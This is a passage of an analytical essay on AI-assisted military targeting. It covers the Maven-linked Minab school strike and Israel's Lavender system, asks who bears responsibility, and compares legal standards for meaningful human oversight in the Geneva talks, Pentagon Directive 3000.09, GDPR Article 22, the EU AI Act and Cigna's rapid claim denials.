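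Finding an object does not establish that it is a legitimate target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that the Americans had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

Maven shortens the kill chain mainly by replacing the work of moving data between separate programs and offices. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, CSET, 2024) reported that an American army corps using Maven could match the output of the targeting staff in the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps reached that figure in exercises, so it may overstate the saving in a real war. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the software had more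 than 100,000 users by September 2026.

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate does not show how long each review took, because officers had chosen many targets well in advance and many people worked in parallel. The officials who have spoken to reporters have described a hurried process, but they have not said how long the review of the Minab site took.

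### Two explanations for Minab

The first officials to speak about the strike blamed people and old records. They told The New York Times (2026) in March that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had prepared the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. They said a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported much the same from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The base had probably been on a list of fixed targets for years, whereas the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving ones.

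*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises an account that Bloomberg published in September from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The officials described three failures: bad intelligence, old satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. Staff had entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why.

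Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. But after the strike, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The users who trusted Maven to do this before February made an omission error, because the feature did not yet exist.

The two explanations are mostly compatible, since the March account explains how a false record came to exist and the September account explains why nobody caught it. But they differ on whether the software mattered. The September sources deserve more weight on that point, because they had worked on the inquiry and spoke after months of further investigation, while the Times was reporting preliminary findings less than two weeks after the strike. But they are also anonymous, and an official who blames a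 contractor's software may be protecting colleagues.

### A review that uses the same record

The school building had once been part of the base. The Times found that a fence had separated the two by 2016, and satellite images showed three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. In 2019, an American analyst noted changes at the site in a tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people planning the strike. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting its entry.

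A reviewer who relies on the same outdated record as the machine cannot catch the machine's error, whether the review takes 20 seconds or five hours. Adding reviewers does not help if they all use the same record. The record for the Minab school described a military site, so checking Maven's recommendation against it would have shown no conflict. A few minutes with a recent satellite image might have revealed the error, and the school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. With Lavender, by contrast, officers could have looked at the intelligence behind a name but were not required to.

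Maven's convenience may make this problem worse. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Joining systems could have brought the 2019 note to the planners' attention, but it could also leave officers with a single screen on which a bad record looks like several sources agreeing.

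Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A warning about a record's age would not have revealed that the building was a school, but it would have given reviewers a reason to check again. If the platform was Maven, this seems to conflict with Bloomberg's account of users who wrongly expected Maven to flag stale records. Whichever platform it was, the warnings suggest that officials could have known an ordinary review was not enough to catch an error caused by a stale record.

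Other safeguards were missing or weak. Officers are supposed to check older Defense Intelligence Agency data against newer imagery. An optional procedure exists for vetting the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

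The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by November 26, when O'Connor's article appeared. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and Bloomberg's sources said in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections.

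One strike is not enough to tell whether Maven makes such errors more or less common. Shabibi's November 2026 study for Airwars and The Intercept compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven was introduced there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79. The comparison undercuts claims that Maven visibly reduced harm, but it does not establish that Maven caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

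### Who took the blame

Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, is the only person convicted in these four cases. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", meaning someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

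In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow raised a different worry about autonomous weapons. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, its programmers could not have predicted the choice and its commander did not make it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because no one had enough knowledge or control.

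Marcus Schulzke replied in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that commanders and designers share responsibility because they set the conditions in which a weapon operates. A commander can be at fault for sending out a weapon likely to make mistakes, even without foreseeing the particular mistake it makes. Sparrow had anticipated this answer and thought it unfair to the commander if the weapon's behaviour was truly unpredictable. His objection is strongest for a weapon that performs well in testing and then fails in a way nobody had reason to expect.

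There was no responsibility gap in Tempe, because Uber's managers and engineers made identifiable choices about braking, staffing and supervision. Elish's term "crumple zone" fits better, but only partly. Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, so she had more than "little control", and her guilt does not depend on a failure of the software. The outcome of the criminal case does resemble a crumple zone, since the driver was convicted and the company that had designed her job was not charged.

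The responsibility gap is even smaller in the Minab case, because Maven is not an autonomous weapon and the error was foreseeable. Old target records are a known danger. In 1999, outdated maps led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but this does little to establish who is to blame, because that person may have had only the outdated record to go on. Punishing only the final approver would create a moral crumple zone, as would punishing only the analyst whose 2019 note went into the wrong system.

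Schulzke's reply implies that responsibility lies with the more senior people who set the pace, left the databases unconnected and allowed the harm-prevention teams to shrink. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

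No one has yet publicly answered for the strike. An American official told the Associated Press, in a July report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in March, and later said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Also in March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the defence secretary to ask what part Maven played in choosing the target. By late September the Pentagon had not answered publicly, saying its investigation was unfinished.

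## What the rules require beyond a signature

The officers who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's junior targets were following a procedure. Whether such an approval is also lawful depends on the rule that applies. A click is enough if the rule requires only a human decision, but it may not be if the rule specifies what the person must know, check or be free to refuse.

### Meaningful human control

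Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013, when it urged governments to require such control over every individual attack. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. They held that the person needs predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, and a chance to intervene in time. An officer who knows only that the target is male does not have the information this standard requires, even if he spends a long time on the decision.

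In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a philosophical definition of "meaningful human control" with two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the people and machines together to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and use the system. If soldiers should not kill civilians, then the fact that a target is a civilian must be able to change the outcome. The second, "tracing", requires that the outcome trace back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

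Neither condition sets a minimum time or requires a person to approve each action. A gun that shoots down incoming shells might meet both without anyone approving each shot. Checking only that Lavender's targets were male fails the first condition, because that check could not distinguish militants from other men. The second condition is harder to judge. By the officers' account, the army knew of the 10% error rate and went ahead, so the deaths may well trace back to commanders who understood the system.

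A defender of the procedure could reply that it did respond to human reasons, because commanders believed speed was worth some mistaken killings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that only morally relevant reasons count, but then their definition does not settle how many mistakes are acceptable, which was the real disagreement over Lavender.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani describe the group's recent work in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). At the March 2026 session, more than 70 states wanted a binding rule covering a weapon from design to use. The proposed wording was either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate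 human judgment and control". A 2025 draft also included a clause on automation bias, an acknowledgement that a person's presence does not guarantee a check.

The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argues that a fixed threshold would ignore differences between weapons and missions, and would restrict armies whose enemies accept no such limit. The two sides disagree less about flexibility than they seem to, since "context-appropriate" also lets the amount of judgement vary. The American wording is weaker mainly because an officer who sincerely trusts the software and approves its advice in seconds is acting in "good faith", though he would have more trouble showing that he took care. Many participants in experiments on automation bias are just as sincere.

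American diplomats also argue that existing law demands human judgement where it matters. Critics tend to underrate this argument. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty binding on all states as customary law. The duty covers every attack, whatever software the army used.

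A 20-second approval is hard to reconcile with that duty if it was the only verification and the officer could have opened the file. The duty depends on what was feasible, and the staffing figures for Gaza suggest that much longer reviews were feasible. But outsiders can seldom judge this, because the army holds the records of how long reviewers took and what else they had to do. A new rule could help by requiring armies to keep such records and show them to an inspector.

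The talks reached a deadline at the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a Swissinfo report quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The United States and others opposed a specific mandate to do so. The 128 member states agreed only to start drafting an instrument. The Science Diplomat, a news site, reported that the experts have two years to draft it and that states left open whether it will be legally binding. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator.

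Since 2021, the ICRC has called on states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the kinds of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies may use them. It also proposes requiring human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. It repeated its call for the two bans in August 2026, as The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. On November 18, during the review conference, it warned in *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026) that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

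### Software that only recommends

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender, because it only proposed names, which officers then approved. States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's proposed ban on using them to target people would forbid a drone that used Lavender's scores to attack by itself. But the same scores could lead to the same deaths without breaking the ban if an officer approved each name after 20 seconds.

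This gives armies a reason to keep a nominal approver. The approver may not make the decision any more accurate, but his presence moves the system into a less regulated category. Drafters could close the gap by counting an approval as human intervention only if the approver had the time, information and authority to refuse. They could also regulate the software directly. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

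The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems. It is not binding, but 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These states agree that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias.

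### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

The requirement concerns what the design allows, so a weapon could meet it even if every operator approved targets in two seconds. Operators must also have certified training, the controls must be easy to understand, and anyone who authorises an attack must use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. But the directive sets no minimum review time and does not require operators to compare the machine's recommendation with independent evidence.

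The directive's key phrase dates from 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in an annotated copy that the 2023 revision left the phrase unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The U.S. government's 2018 paper for the CCW talks, *Human Machine Interaction in the Development Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, calls it a flexible term because no single level of human judgement suits every context. On this reading, a commander can exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon before it selects a target. Mako and Al-Thani give the example of a system defending against drones, which may need less human input at the moment of firing than an attack drone over a city.

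A crew under missile attack may have only seconds, and a mandatory pause could kill them. This is a good reason not to impose the same minimum review on every weapon, but it doesn't justify having no minimum for a planned strike on a family home, where the army chooses the time. A rule could easily distinguish between the two. The Lieber Institute article suggests minimum review protocols and stricter control for high-risk functions, and warns that without such safeguards the flexible standard may become "more formal than substantive".

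The directive is much stricter about approving weapons than about approving targets. Three senior officials must agree before most autonomous weapons enter formal development, and three must agree again before forces receive them, unless the deputy secretary of defence waives the review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, including those that find targets and present them to an operator, provided the operator keeps control over which ones to attack. The directive does not define how much an operator must do to keep that control.

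Systems that are not weapons fall outside the directive. Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire, is probably one of them. Even if the Pentagon counted it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, Maven would avoid the senior review. The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also blurred. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they can act autonomously.

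### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue the update and requires the secretary to review the text every year after that. The update is meant to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The order does not instruct the secretary to keep, strengthen or drop the clause on human judgement. It mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it.

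The order requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Having a human on the loop would meet that definition, and so might having someone review the results after an attack. The requirement is therefore weaker than approval before each strike, but the order does not make it a substitute for the existing clause.

The deadline passed on September 3, and by early December no new text had been publicly reported. Federal law requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they may learn of one before the public does. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how he would limit the risks if the revision sped up the fielding of weapons, shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to use human judgement.

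The wording matters more now because the Pentagon is trying to remove limits set by its suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and took coercive measures against Anthropic when the company refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. If vendors cannot add conditions, the law and the Pentagon's own policy are the main limits left.

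### Token involvement in European law

The problem of nominal human approval has already come up in European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, usually with a right to have a person intervene. A literal reading of "solely" would let a company avoid the rule by paying someone to approve each decision without reviewing it.

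The EU's data protection regulators rejected that reading in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. Human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who approves in seconds without opening the file would fail this test.

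In a case decided by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023, the German credit agency SCHUFA had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, both firms might avoid answering for the automated part, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

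By the same reasoning, Lavender's score would count as the decision wherever officers treated it as an order. This is only an analogy, because the GDPR does not govern military operations, but it shows that lawmakers can write a rule that depends on a signature's influence on the result rather than its mere presence.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies build and use "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate provision requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

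These duties would rule out a reviewer with no power to refuse, but might not rule out one who never uses that power, because Article 14 sets no minimum review time or required rate of catching errors. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, since teaching students about it helped only a little. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because a second person looking at the same screen made no difference in Skitka's experiment.

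Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to delay it until December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. Even then, Article 14 will not apply to targeting software, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

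The closest civilian parallel to the 20-second approvals comes from American health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company would pay for. When the two did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to reject. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

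Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because patients had already received the treatment. The last point is true, but those patients could still receive the bill.

The doctors' signatures had a legal purpose, because many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. If the report is right, a doctor signed each Cigna denial without making a medical judgement. Patients sued in a federal court in California in July 2023, arguing among other things that their insurance plans had promised them a decision by a medical director. In 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead, without deciding whether those were valid.

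Under European regulators' guidelines on Article 22, the denials would almost certainly count as solely automated, whether or not PxDx was AI. But the AI Act might not apply. A simple matching tool may fall outside its definition of AI, and its list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but does not clearly cover the refusal of claims.

Cigna's patients could also appeal, although the company expected only about 5% of them to do so. Much of civilian law relies on correcting mistakes afterward in this way. If an army wrongly marks someone as a militant, that person does not know about the decision and cannot contest it in time, so any effective check has to come before the strike.

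### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks most such rules are a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Much of the evidence for this comes from the automation bias experiments. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate because they assume people can do this job. An agency can justify adopting a dubious algorithm by pointing to the human who has the final say, then blame that human when the algorithm fails.

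On this view, better wording would not solve the problem, because a rule that demands "meaningful" oversight still assumes that somebody can provide it. Green would move the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the agency's case.

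One reply to Green is that a person can be involved for reasons other than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several, including slowing a process down, protecting the dignity of the people affected and giving them someone to hold accountable. They argue that lawmakers should state which role they want a person to play and then design the system around it. This answers Green only where the person performs that role, and someone who approves a strike in seconds neither slows the process nor treats the target with much dignity.

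Green's first claim is also too strong if it means that oversight always fails. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice much less often than civilians did, and people who had to form their own view first relied less on bad recommendations. These varied results support his demand for evidence about each arrangement more than they support giving up on reviewers.

A weakness of Green's alternative is that an institution can rubber-stamp a system as easily as an officer can rubber-stamp a target. Before using Lavender widely, the Israeli army justified it with a single sample check. Green would require public approval to prevent this, but an army will not publish how it finds its enemies. A legislative committee with access to secret material could give approval on the public's behalf, if it could see the error rates and stop the programme.

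Approval in advance also cannot replace checks on individual targets. A review of Maven before the war might have found that the system drew on old databases and lacked warnings its users expected, but the review would not have found that one building in Minab had become a school.
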